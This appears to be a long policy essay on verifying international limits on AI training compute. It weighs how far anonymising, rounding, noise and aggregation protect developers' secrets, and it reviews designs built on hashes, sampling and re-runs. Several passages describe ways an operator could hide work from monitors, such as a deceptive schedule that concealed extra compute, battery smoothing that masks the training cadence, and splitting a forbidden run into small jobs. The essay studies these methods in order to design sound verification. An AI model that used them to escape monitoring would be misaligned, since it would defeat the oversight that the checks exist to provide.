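In November 2011, Google released 29 days of job records from a cluster of about 11,000 computers so that academics could study scheduling. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* explains how Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein prepared the data. The records contained little about individual people, and Google mainly wanted to hide details of its hardware, software and unreleased products.

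The team replaced user and job names with keyed hashes, meaningless codes that nobody can recompute without a secret key. It turned software versions into ranks, so 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 became 1, 2 and 3. It expressed memory and processor use as fractions of the largest machine's capacity, with limited precision. It left the timing of events in the release.

Each job name was always hashed to the same code so that researchers could follow a job across runs. Anyone who identifies one record can therefore identify every other record with that code. Timing can be enough to identify the first record. Reiss and colleagues warn that an outsider could recognise Gmail in such data from a spike in failed tasks on the date of a publicised outage.

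A hashed log from an AI developer would be easier to interpret than Google's. Meta, for example, has published the chip count of its main Llama 3 run and the number of interruptions over 54 days, and few other jobs could match both figures. Anyone who found the run in a hashed log would also learn the hashed ID of the user who submitted it, and could look up that user's other jobs. Shifting every date by the same secret amount would hide the actual dates but not the intervals between restarts. Stretching the intervals as well would make the log's chip-hours wrong.

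The operator could prevent linking by giving every record a new code, but the verifier needs to link records from the same run. Reflection, for example, restarted Beam's pretraining about a hundred times. If each restart received a new code, a developer could present one forbidden run as a hundred permitted ones. A reasonable compromise would be to give each large run one code and users none.

The operator could then report small jobs as a single total. In the Kalos cluster, everything except pretraining used 6% of the chip time. For 16,384 H100s over a year, 6% comes to about 8.6 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. That is slightly above a limit of 10^25, so the verifier couldn't rule out a forbidden run split into small jobs. The operator would have to list a few of the larger jobs separately to bring the remainder below the limit.

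Google's rescaling was weaker than its hashing. Many programs fully use exactly one processor core, which produces a spike in the data. Reiss and colleagues could still see the spike after rounding to the nearest fifth of a core, so a reader could work out which fraction represented one core. Rescaled chip counts have the same weakness. If the smallest jobs in a log each use 0.0061% of the cluster and the others use whole multiples of that, the smallest jobs probably use one chip and the cluster has about 16,400 chips.

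Free text is even harder to clean. Reiss and colleagues consider it generally impossible to release free-form logs without extensive work on their contents. In the OPT-175B logbook, for example, the names of some tools revealed the cloud provider. According to *Trace Wringing for Program Trace Privacy*, many organisations have stopped sharing records of how their programs run because clever readers keep undoing the anonymisation.

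To protect its most difficult competitive secrets, Google released data from only one older cluster, which had ordinary hardware and ran a varied mix of work. A verifier could not accept this selection, because the forbidden run might be in a cluster the operator left out.

But the verifier could itself choose at random which chips' logs to inspect. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and one run uses 16,384 of them. A random sample of 20 chips would have a 97% chance of including at least one from that run, but only about a 0.16% chance of including any from a given eight-chip experiment. Sampling therefore detects large runs without exposing most of the research around them, although the verifier would need larger samples to estimate a run's size precisely.

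### Taking fewer readings

Power data can stop being useful to the verifier before it becomes safe for the inspected party. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector using a facility's power meter found nearly all large training runs at two readings a second, but only 33% at one reading a second.

Averaging had a similar effect. The detector still found 94% of runs when each reading was the average of the previous half-second, but only 32% with one-second averages. An average over exactly one training step cancels the swing between high and low power. More generally, the share of a swing that survives is

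|sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

where f is the number of steps per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. With one step per second and one-second averages, nothing survives. Llama 3's estimated cadence was much slower, about 0.16 steps per second, so the same averaging would leave 96% of the swing. A meter too coarse for the detector in the study could thus have recorded Llama 3's step time almost perfectly. With one-minute averages, at most about 3% of the swing would survive.

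Taking fewer readings is less safe than averaging. At one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 steps per second looks like 0.1 steps per second, and a rival who roughly knows the true cadence could convert it back. The same effect also helps the verifier. Two readings a second were enough in the simulations partly because the meter did not filter out fast changes before taking each reading. A meter that did would need about 3.4 readings a second.

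Hourly energy readings hide the rhythm of training steps almost completely, but still show when a large run started and ended. They can also put a loose bound on computation. In their separate study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy over a period to calculate how much work an operator could hide, so hourly reporting would not weaken that check.

The bound is loose because the energy used per operation varies widely. On an A100, 16-bit arithmetic took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers involved. Even a verifier who knows the format can therefore infer an honest operator's compute only to within a factor of about two. Across all the formats in the study, energy per operation varied 25-fold. One deceptive schedule hid extra work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without changing the total energy. Hourly energy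 readings are therefore more useful for confirming that a supposedly idle site is idle than for confirming that a busy site stayed just below a limit.

Discarding most of the data from a probe on a single chip can protect very little. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier was only slightly less accurate after they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. Most of the signal from AI work was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the reduced rate of about 39,000 readings a second was still enough to capture nearly all of that range.

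That rate is close to the 47,000 readings a second that Maia and colleagues used to reconstruct the layers of neural networks. It would still give about 600 readings for each forward pass through one Llama 3 layer. Removing more than 99% of the readings would therefore hardly inconvenience the verifier, but it would also do little to stop a similar attack.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked with nine measurements from each chip, read once a second, which is much slower than those rates. Readings that slow would hide the layers, but not necessarily the batch settings. An operator could also ask to leave out memory use, the measurement most closely tied to model size, if the detector worked well enough without it.

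Nvidia restricts profiling to administrators by default, which protects a cloud customer from other customers on the same machine. This would not do much to limit what an inspector could infer, because the inspected operator is usually the administrator and may have agreed to hand over the measurements.

### Adding chips together

Combining measurements from many chips does nearly the opposite of averaging over time. It removes the differences between chips, which are the main sign of the parallelism strategy in power data, but keeps the cadence of training steps. Kimpson and colleagues mixed a large training run with other work behind one meter, and their detector still found every run, even when training was only a fifth of the load. A facility meter is therefore a fairly good compromise if the verifier needs to know whether a site is training and the developer can accept disclosing its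 step time.

Total power demand may reveal more about a company's users than about its researchers. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated data centres in which chips served users first and ran queued jobs with the remaining capacity. They based the simulation on 98,000 jobs from a scientific computing centre and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's cloud.

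The number of running jobs changed little when people submitted more or fewer jobs, because the queue absorbed the difference. Changes in user demand affected power much more directly. When demand fell, queued jobs filled some of the gaps, which made total power steadier at many mixes of queued and user-driven work, but power still changed substantially from one quarter-hour to the next.

So an observer with quarter-hourly power readings from a mixed site could infer little about when researchers submitted small experiments, and more about when customers were busy. Majumder and colleagues did not model cooling or batteries, which might obscure the timing further. Their queued jobs are also a poor stand-in for a pretraining run on 16,384 chips, which would be hard to miss in any power total.

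### Rounding

Rounding compute to one significant figure does little to hide a model's size. Llama 3's 3.8 × 10^25 training operations would become 4 × 10^25. A rival who assumed 20 tokens per parameter would then estimate 577 billion parameters instead of 563 billion. The model actually has 405 billion, so the assumption alone causes an error of 158 billion, and rounding adds only 14 billion.

How much protection rounding gives also depends on the first digit. A reported value of 1 × 10^25 could stand for anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^25, but a reported 9 × 10^25 is within about 6% of the true value. If a limit is set at 10^25, a developer just below it and another 40% above it could report the same number.

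Ranges work better, provided one boundary is exactly at the limit. The choice of range matters a great deal:

| What the operator reports about Llama 3's compute | What a rival could infer about its size, at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion |
| 4 × 10^25 | 540 to 612 billion |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 290 to 910 billion |
| Above 10^25 | At least 290 billion |

The last row is as useful as the first to a verifier enforcing a limit of 10^25. The verifier might still want finer ranges near the limit, to look more closely at runs that almost reached it.

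The European Union's Model Documentation Form, a template in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes model size both as a number with at least two significant figures and as a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion parameters. With two significant figures, a rival would learn nearly everything it wanted to know about Llama 3's size. With the range, the size would be uncertain by a factor of five, which is less than the uncertainty if the rival knew only that training compute was above 10^25 operations.

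Rounding also does little to hide how efficiently a developer uses its chips. Beam's pretraining took 3.2 million chip-hours. If Reflection had reported 3 million, anyone who knew the model's size and token count would have calculated that the chips averaged 14% of their peak throughput instead of 13%.

Rounded timestamps can also give a precise average when they span many steps. If a thousand training steps take 6,200 seconds, timestamps rounded to the nearest second give the average step time, 6.2 seconds, to within about a thousandth of a second.

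If the operator rounds the figures and keeps the originals, the verifier has only the operator's word that the run was below the limit. Rounding limits what the verifier learns from the evidence, but the verifier needs a separate reason to trust that evidence.

### Adding noise

An operator could instead add random errors, but simple noise tends to average out. If every reported step time had an independent random error of 10%, a rival could average 10,000 steps and reduce the error to about 0.1%. Reiss and colleagues make the same point about tasks within a job, whose reported needs can be averaged because they are probably similar.

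Averaging repeated readings wouldn't remove a fixed, secret distortion. But most logs contain totals as well as their parts, such as the power drawn by a site and by each of its racks. Each total gives the reader an equation linking the distorted values, and with enough equations the reader can solve for the distortion.

Differential privacy is a more rigorous approach. It limits how much any single record can affect a published result. Let D and D′ be two logs that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method M of publishing results is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

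P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 0.1, including a particular job can change the probability of any result by no more than a factor of about 1.1. To achieve this for a count of jobs, the operator adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or about 10 jobs.

Reiss and colleagues note that differential privacy preserves aggregate facts by design, so it does not address many of a company's competitive concerns. In an AI inspection, those aggregates can be what the company needs to hide. Suppose a log contains 100,000 jobs in the same proportions as Kalos, with about 93% of them evaluations. An error of 10 jobs would not hide that proportion, which suggests that the owner develops language models.

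Differential privacy for single records also doesn't protect a pattern spread over many jobs. Together, k records can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, a ladder of 50 test models, with one record each, could change it by a factor of almost 150.

Noise that hides whether any one job is included in a total of chip-hours also hides the large training runs a verifier is looking for, because the noise has to be at least comparable in size to the largest job. Llama 3's 54 days of training used about 21 million chip-hours, and the noise would typically be about that large even with the fairly weak protection of ε = 1. A run at a limit of 10^25 operations needs only about 7 million chip-hours, so the verifier could not reliably detect it from the total.

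The operator could choose a weaker guarantee or redefine what it wants to protect, but it would then need a way to judge how much noise is enough. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025), which is about official statistics such as censuses, argues that an agency must be able to measure the risk of disclosure to work this out. The agency also has to decide how certain an outsider can become before that certainty counts as a disclosure.

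AI developers would face the same decision. In the simplified example with 16,384 chips and 28 possible parallelism strategies, a blind guess would be right 3.6% of the time. A company would have to decide whether it could accept a rival being 20% sure of its strategy, or 50% sure.

### Smoothing the power at its source

Data centres have reasons besides secrecy to flatten their power use, because large swings can disturb the electricity grid. Wang and colleagues cite Choukse and colleagues (2025) on large training jobs whose power swings must be controlled with software, hardware or energy storage. For example, software can give waiting chips filler work, and a battery can charge when the chips communicate and discharge when they calculate.

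According to Kimpson and colleagues, a large enough battery could make the load look flat without slowing training. Neither a spy nor a verifier could then see the training cadence at the facility meter. The operator would have to pay for the equipment and replace it as it wore out, and would lose some energy each time the battery charged and discharged.

Partial smoothing of power draw has much less effect than near-complete smoothing. When the simulated power system removed half of the swing near the training cadence, detection fell by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% to 100% of the swing at the frequencies least favourable to the verifier reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. A developer that smoothed its power only a little would still reveal its step time, though thorough smoothing could itself arouse suspicion.

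The verifier could respond by placing a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the battery were inside the rack, as *EasyRider* proposes, the meter would have to move closer to the chips. There it might pick up differences between chips that the facility's total would hide.

A developer could also disguise the cadence by varying how much work the chips do in each step. One version of this hid the cadence in 73% of five-minute observations, but a small language model needed 93% more training data and computing to reach the same loss. A developer would be very unlikely to accept that much overhead just to keep its step time secret.

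### Totals and patterns

Daley calls the ability to separate evidence of compliance from everything else in a record "filterability". The inspected party should also be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Daley reports that recent research on minimal disclosure has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. The research has not shown that a whole inspection regime could do the same against a hostile state. Even so, measuring the leakage would give both sides a better basis for negotiation than guessing at it.

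Coarsening works best when a verifier needs only a total to check compliance with a treaty, because adding up the data removes most of the detail. A verifier can compare a run's chip-hours with a limit without seeing the experiments that preceded it. It can also check the bandwidth between groups of chips, as in the arrangement that Scher and Thiergart describe, without knowing how a developer would divide a model within a group. The operator still has to disclose roughly how much computing it used or how it limited its network, but it can keep most of its training recipe secret.

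Questions about patterns are much harder, because the rhythm or traffic that reveals training also reveals the step time or the parallelism strategy. If the rhythm is the evidence of training, blurring the signal enough to hide it also removes the evidence. A verifier might need only a label, but some person or device has to examine the detailed signal to produce it.

An operator that coarsens its data too much may also invite a more intrusive inspection. Daley describes a loop in which a state restricts its data for fear of spying, which makes the other side less certain that the state is complying and leads it to demand more access. For example, a developer that insisted on hourly energy readings to hide its step time might then face a demand for a current probe on every chip.

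## How much do repeated and combined disclosures undo this protection?

How well coarsening protects a secret depends on what else the verifier has. An agreement might run for ten years and supply several kinds of record every month. A verifier can combine different records of one run, collect the same record repeatedly, or choose each question based on the last answer. Each method can reveal facts that no single disclosure contained. Lawyers and intelligence officials call this the mosaic effect, where items that seem harmless on their own reveal a secret when combined.

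### Mosaics in espionage and nuclear secrecy

In the 1970s, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued American intelligence agencies for intercepting their messages. The National Security Agency refused to confirm whether it had. The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) accepted the refusal and described foreign intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger spying. For example, a foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could have compared whose messages had been intercepted and whose hadn't, and might have learned which circuits the agency monitored.

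*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) quotes the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 guidance on combined disclosures. One shipping record might show a quantity too small to matter, but enough of them together would reveal how much material a programme produced. The Commission therefore wanted officials to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

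Officials have disagreed about whether to protect a compilation or its individual pieces. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued that a compilation of unclassified facts should stay unclassified if the compiler has added nothing of substance, because an adversary could assemble it too. In his view, if the compilation is sensitive, officials should have classified one or more of its key pieces. NASA's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), allows officials to classify a compilation if it reveals an association that its individual items do not.

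Quist's approach suits an inspected developer better. The developer can't control how a verifier uses records it already has, but it can withhold the record that would complete the picture, if it knows which one that is. The mosaic argument is also easy to abuse, because an operator could use it to refuse almost any request. The judges in *Halkin* deferred to the government partly because courts know too little about intelligence to judge such claims.

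### Combining records of one run

Llama 3 shows how quickly separate clues fit together. The following table assumes that the observer has read each record correctly.

| Record | What it gives alone | What it adds to the records above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log and chip inventory | Parameters × training tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 | |
| Gradient traffic | 405 billion parameters | 15.6 trillion training tokens |
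| Step time | Parameters × tokens per batch ≈ 6.8 × 10^18 | A batch of 16.7 million tokens |
| Pipeline messages | A width of 16,384 | About 126 layers |

The first product is the total compute, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, divided by six. Dividing that product by the parameter count gives the number of training tokens, and dividing the step-time product by the same count gives the batch size. The last row relies on the rule of thumb that each layer of a standard transformer has about 12 × width² parameters, or 3.2 billion here. The exact match with Llama 3's 126 layers is partly luck, since the same rule gives 87 layers for the 70-billion-parameter version instead of the actual 80.

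Extra records also help an observer correct mistakes. Someone who misread Llama 3's gradient traffic as a plain two-byte exchange would calculate 607 billion parameters. The step time would then imply a batch of about 1,360 sequences, which is a strange size, so the observer would probably look for an error. The other misreading gives 810 billion parameters and a plausible batch of 8.4 million tokens, but the observer could catch it from the size of a checkpoint. A 5.7-terabyte checkpoint would hold only seven bytes per parameter, too few for the usual set-ups, whereas the correct count of 405 billion gives the common 14.

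An ambiguous record therefore protects less than it seems to when examined alone. This complicates verification. Baker and colleagues recommend up to six largely independent layers of evidence so that a weakness in one does not let cheating go undetected, but the additional layers also give a rival more information with which to resolve the ambiguity.

Following Quist, the developer might withhold the gradient traffic and the checkpoint size, the two records that give the parameter count most directly. But an observer with the pipeline messages could still work out the width and guess 128 layers from the number of pieces. The rule of thumb would then give 412 billion parameters, which is less than 2% too high, so the developer would have to withhold the pipeline messages as well. The learning rate and the data mixture would stay hidden either way.

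### Asking the same question again

Independent noise averages out over repeated reports just as it does over the steps of one run. If each report of a fixed quantity has a random error of 20%, averaging 25 reports reduces the error to about 4%, and averaging 400 reduces it to about 1%. Daily reporting produces 25 reports in less than a month.

Rounding doesn't have this weakness, and neither does adding the same secret error every time, because an unchanged number always produces the same result. But neither method hides changes well. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that receives regular counts of how many of its staff are getting prenatal care. The count does not identify anyone, but if it rises on the day that one employee took off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess what the appointment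 was for.

Suppose a data centre adds the same secret 1.2 million chip-hours to each month's total. It reports 9.2 million for March and 9.7 million for April. The verifier doesn't know either true total, but it can subtract the March report from the April one, which cancels the added hours and shows that use rose by exactly 0.5 million.

Repeatedly reporting which range a value falls in reveals when it crosses a boundary. The most protective report of Llama 3's compute that was still useful was whether it exceeded 10^25 operations. If Meta had answered that question daily during the run, the answer would have changed on day 18. A rival could infer that the cluster was performing between 5.6 and 5.9 × 10^23 operations a day. If power data then showed that training lasted 54 days, the rival would know that the run used between 3.0 and 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

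A single answer at the end of the run would hide when the crossing happened. But Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

### How the losses add up

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any published result. Under its basic rule for combining reports, k reports, each with privacy parameter ε, have a combined parameter of at most kε. A hundred reports at ε = 0.1 therefore have a combined parameter of up to 10. In one report, a record can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. Across all hundred, the limit rises to about 22,000, which offers almost no protection.

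Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, also give an advanced bound from earlier work:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k × ln(1/δ))

Here δ is a small extra probability that the guarantee may fail. With δ = 10^-6, the hundred reports add up to 1.05 + 5.26, or about 6.3, and the factor falls to roughly 550, which is better but still weak protection.

With many reports, the basic rule gives a worse number than the advanced bound because it covers even extremely unlikely outcomes. In Steinke's example, the loss reaches its maximum only if the random errors in all the reports point the same way, which for a hundred reports has a probability of one in 2^100. The advanced bound takes this rarity into account, but it doesn't help when there are few reports. For ten reports it gives 1.8, while the basic rule gives 1, and at these settings it becomes the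 better of the two after about 35. Kairouz and colleagues prove the exact limit, so better mathematics can't stop the loss from accumulating.

Noise can also stop protecting data much more abruptly. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database of n secret yes-or-no facts that answers questions of the form "how many of these records are a yes?" They proved that if every answer's error is much smaller than √n, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database by asking about enough random groups of records. The attacker doesn't need many more than n questions.

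In a log of 10,000 jobs, each of which either was or wasn't a training run, √n is 100. Errors of a few jobs per answer would therefore give almost no protection against someone who could ask tens of thousands of questions. An inspector with a short questionnaire would ask far fewer, but a verifier with a search tool that counted jobs by any combination of date, length and chip count could ask that many in an afternoon. The operator should therefore consider which searches the tool allows as well as how accurate its answers are.

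### Choosing the next question

A verifier that can choose each question based on earlier answers needs few questions to narrow down an operation count. Suppose the range from 10^24 to 10^26 operations is divided into 1,024 levels, each about 0.45% above the last. Asking whether the count is above the middle level eliminates half of them, and each further question can eliminate half of the rest. Ten questions leave one level, because 2^10 = 1,024.

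For Llama 3, the first five would go as follows:

1. Above 1.00 × 10^25? Yes.
2. Above 3.16 × 10^25? Yes.
3. Above 5.62 × 10^25? No.
4. Above 4.22 × 10^25? No.
5. Above 3.65 × 10^25? Yes.

The verifier would already know that the run used between 3.65 × 10^25 and 4.22 × 10^25 operations. If the parties had instead fixed ten thresholds in advance, the verifier could have learned only which of 11 ranges the total fell in.

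Negotiators may need to revise the threshold because, as Daley notes, better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can achieve. If inspectors are allowed to apply each new threshold to old runs, every revision amounts to another query about those runs. The composition bounds for differential privacy hold even when an adversary chooses each query based on earlier answers, but they don't apply to exact answers, which contain no noise.

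### What the verifier learns elsewhere, and later

The verifier would also have sources other than inspections. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six layers and list satellite images and public information as supplements. Daley adds hiring, publications, electricity use and supply-chain movements, and argues that, combined with these sources, even a narrow report could become evidence about a laboratory's schedule. For example, a report that a run had crossed the limit, substation readings showing when it began, and advertisements for testers of a new product might together suggest a release date.

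Totals that identify no one can still be sensitive when combined with outside knowledge. The Department of Justice describes a 1982 ruling that let the US Navy withhold the total quantities of each drug dispensed by the doctor's office that serves Congress. The records named no patients, but the district court thought someone who knew what the drugs were for could learn intimate details of the patients' care. The ruling was under appeal when the department summarised it.

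The developer may later supply some of the missing context itself by publishing one model's size, batch size and parallelism strategy. A verifier that kept the power trace of that run would then have a labelled example, which it could use to interpret traces of the developer's unpublished models. Hardware researchers similarly train their recognisers on known networks.

Daley argues that the inspected party must consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with future AI systems as well as current ones. A power trace that doesn't reveal a batch size today may reveal one later. How much this matters depends on the secret. A company's recipe may be obsolete before anybody extracts it, while a government would still care about patterns in how quickly a country gathers chips for an urgent project.

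### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's loop of restricted data and growing demands also runs through domestic politics. In full, it goes like this:

1. The data that would show compliance also supports other inferences, about experiments, outages or military work.
2. The inspected state fears those inferences and restricts the data. It plans for the worst case, because it can't know how well its adversary will analyse the records.
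3. With less data, the other side remains unsure whether the state is complying.
4. Officials and politicians whose consent the agreement needs cite that doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
5. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid.

Better analysis may detect more cheating from the same data, but it also extracts more secrets, so the inspected state may offer less data. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

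The fourth step draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, critics pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that favoured the cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard this would be to do. The science limited the range of reasonable answers, but politicians had to decide how much risk to accept.

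Kimpson and colleagues calculated bounds on hidden work that provide figures for a similar dispute in AI verification. A critic could quote the worst case, 1.16 times a machine's capacity, as proof that power monitoring is worthless. A negotiator would have to ask for extra information and reruns of the declared work to get the much lower figure of 0.059.

Daley supports the loop with historical parallels but does not measure its strength. Baker's nuclear history suggests that the loop can run the other way. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. When Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments responded by strengthening the system. States can evidently become more willing to grant access, either because early inspections do little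 harm or because the danger becomes more obvious.

There seems to be no public measurement of how much repeated nuclear or chemical inspections revealed beyond what inspectors came to check. Baker compares how well the inspection systems detected violations, and countries that lost secrets had little reason to announce it. Nuclear experience would be an imperfect guide because a few records from one training run can reveal much of a model's design, while yearly warhead counts don't reveal how a warhead is designed, however many years they are repeated. Chemical inspections are a closer comparison because they can expose trade secrets, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

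### Filterability

Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else in a record. The idea builds on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over collected information, and it rules out relying on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need.

Before a system goes into use, a technical body would specify what the system could reveal, then test how much it leaks when somebody repeats questions or combines the answers with other data. The daily question about Llama 3's compute would pass a test that looked at only one answer, since "above 10^25" reveals little, but it would fail a test that looked at 54 answers in a row.

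Daley expects that filterability will only slow the loop. Filtering can't restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, and checking the filter is itself a form of monitoring. Joint tests could at least establish shared facts before governments take fixed positions. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban spent two decades on such work, which is far too long for AI.

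### Limiting the total

An agreement could set a disclosure budget for its whole duration. Steinke describes the formal version, in which designers fix the total privacy loss and divide it among the reports. A 54-day run, however, appears in at most three of the 120 monthly reports in a ten-year agreement. The other 117 reveal nothing further about it, so the designers can set the noise by the run's total contribution. For a run like Llama 3's and a total ε of 1, the noise in each report would still be about 21 million chip-hours, while the whole 16,384-chip cluster can supply only 12 million in a month.

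A cruder budget could limit the number of answers. A verifier that receives 120 monthly yes-or-no answers could in principle learn 120 bits of information. If each answer has a 99% chance of being "compliant", the verifier learns only about 10 bits on average, because it expected nearly all of the answers. Each answer to the halving questions above reveals a full bit. A budget should therefore favour questions to which an honest party nearly always gives the same answer.

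The 1963 test-ban argument over three or seven inspections a year was also about a disclosure budget, measured in visits. Counting visits works poorly for AI because one minute of flow records can reveal a parallelism strategy that years of hourly energy readings would not.

Fixing the questions in advance prevents a verifier from using each answer to narrow down a secret number, but it also tells a cheating operator what the verifier will and won't examine. As a compromise, the verifier could be allowed to ask follow-up questions only after an anomaly of a kind both sides had defined beforehand. But the operator might then have to disclose the detail it wanted to protect in order to prove that an anomaly was innocent.

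Retention limits would reduce the danger from future analysis if the verifier actually deleted the data. The inspected party can check that data was deleted from a shared server, but not from an intelligence agency's archive, so a promise to delete records is most credible when they never leave the site.

Rotating inspectors would limit how much any one person learns about a company's methods, which matters if inspectors later work for the company's rivals. But their agency would keep the files, and each new inspector would know less about what was normal at the site and might need to ask more questions. If the verifier is a rival state, its engineers can also interview every inspector who returns.

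## Can compliance be checked without handing over the records?

Redaction and noise alter the records a verifier receives. The inspected party could instead keep the full records on site, let machines that both sides accept examine them, and release only an agreed answer. The verifier could then use detailed evidence, such as the traffic within a training step, without being able to take it off site.

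Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with warheads. Radiation measurements can confirm that a warhead is real, but they can also reveal its design, so researchers developed information barriers, systems that analyse the measurements out of the inspector's sight and show only a pass or a fail. One of them, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware, and both sides can inspect all of it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that in three decades of trying, nuclear researchers have not produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very simple chip. An information barrier for AI would need to be far more complex, because it would have to run an entire language model.

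### Hashes, challenges and re-runs

Cankaya's proposal relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code, called a hash, that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the data or to find different data with the same hash. An operator that hands over a file's hash today can prove next year that it hasn't changed the file. A hash is typically 32 bytes long, whether it represents an email or Llama 3's 5.7-terabyte checkpoint. If the data is easy to guess, like a batch size, the operator has to mix in a secret random number before hashing it. Otherwise the verifier could hash every plausible value and look for a match.

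The design works as follows:

1. The operator groups its servers into units that can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. A unit that serves users might contain a few hundred chips.
2. A tap on each link copies everything that passes and hashes it in small groups of packets. The tap does not interpret the traffic, and it sends out only the hashes.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same stream. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
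4. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes represents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choices through a one-way link to an isolated group of computers inside the operator's data centre.
6. The operator gives those computers the original traffic, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
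7. The isolated group consists of at least three small clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the computation again and compares the results. It then applies the treaty's rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.
8. If the clusters agree, the system releases an answer in a fixed format. When nothing is wrong, the answer may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

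The operator fails the check outright if it can't produce data that matches a hash. A different result on a re-run leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters' answers differ, no answer leaves the site until someone finds out why.

### Why a few samples can be enough

Re-running everything would require about as many chips as the operator has. Random samples are much cheaper. If a share p of the records break the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

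1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting violations that make up 1% of the records, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

A limit on the compute of a single run is less convenient to check, because the same run makes up a smaller share of a larger site's work. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 5% of a year's work for 16,384 H100s. If each sample checked one random moment on one chip, 60 samples would have a 95% chance of including the run. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 370 samples for the same chance. That is still very little re-running, but the sampling only works if the records cover everything the chips did. Cankaya suggests testing whether they do by comparing the work accounted for in the records with the work the hardware could have done.

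### Six layers and a neutral data centre

Cankaya's design develops one of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. The table follows their assessment except in the last column, which is a judgement about the inspected party's secrets.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What the verifier might learn besides compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers | Little, if the chips are secure |
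| Network taps | Vetted devices intercept the data that chips exchange | Difficult to build, install and secure | Little, if the analysis stays isolated |
| Analog sensors | Trusted chips re-run declared work, and power readings show whether it adds up | Needs new sensors and separate trusted clusters | Little, if the readings stay on site |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | Whatever the staff decide to tell |
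| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie without being caught | Whatever comes up in conversation |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings | Anything the spies can find |

The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, but they are the hardest to restrict to questions about compliance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can inspect a program and confirm that it keeps and sends only what the task requires. Nobody can check an inspector's memory this way. Baker and colleagues expect that the three technical layers could still be circumvented until there has been substantial research and testing, so an early agreement might have to rely on the layers that depend on people, which reveal more.

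*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes moving the analysis to a neutral data centre that both states build, maintain and guard. The inspected party's own hardware produces commitments to the data. The party later reveals that data inside the neutral centre, where programs check it and release only the results.

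The commitments could come from taps or from confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret even while a program uses it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

A single neutral centre would be easier to guard than an isolated cluster at every site, but the operator's most sensitive data would have to travel there, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya's basic design avoids this transfer. The centre would also protect the verifier's secrets. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

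### Proofs that reveal nothing else

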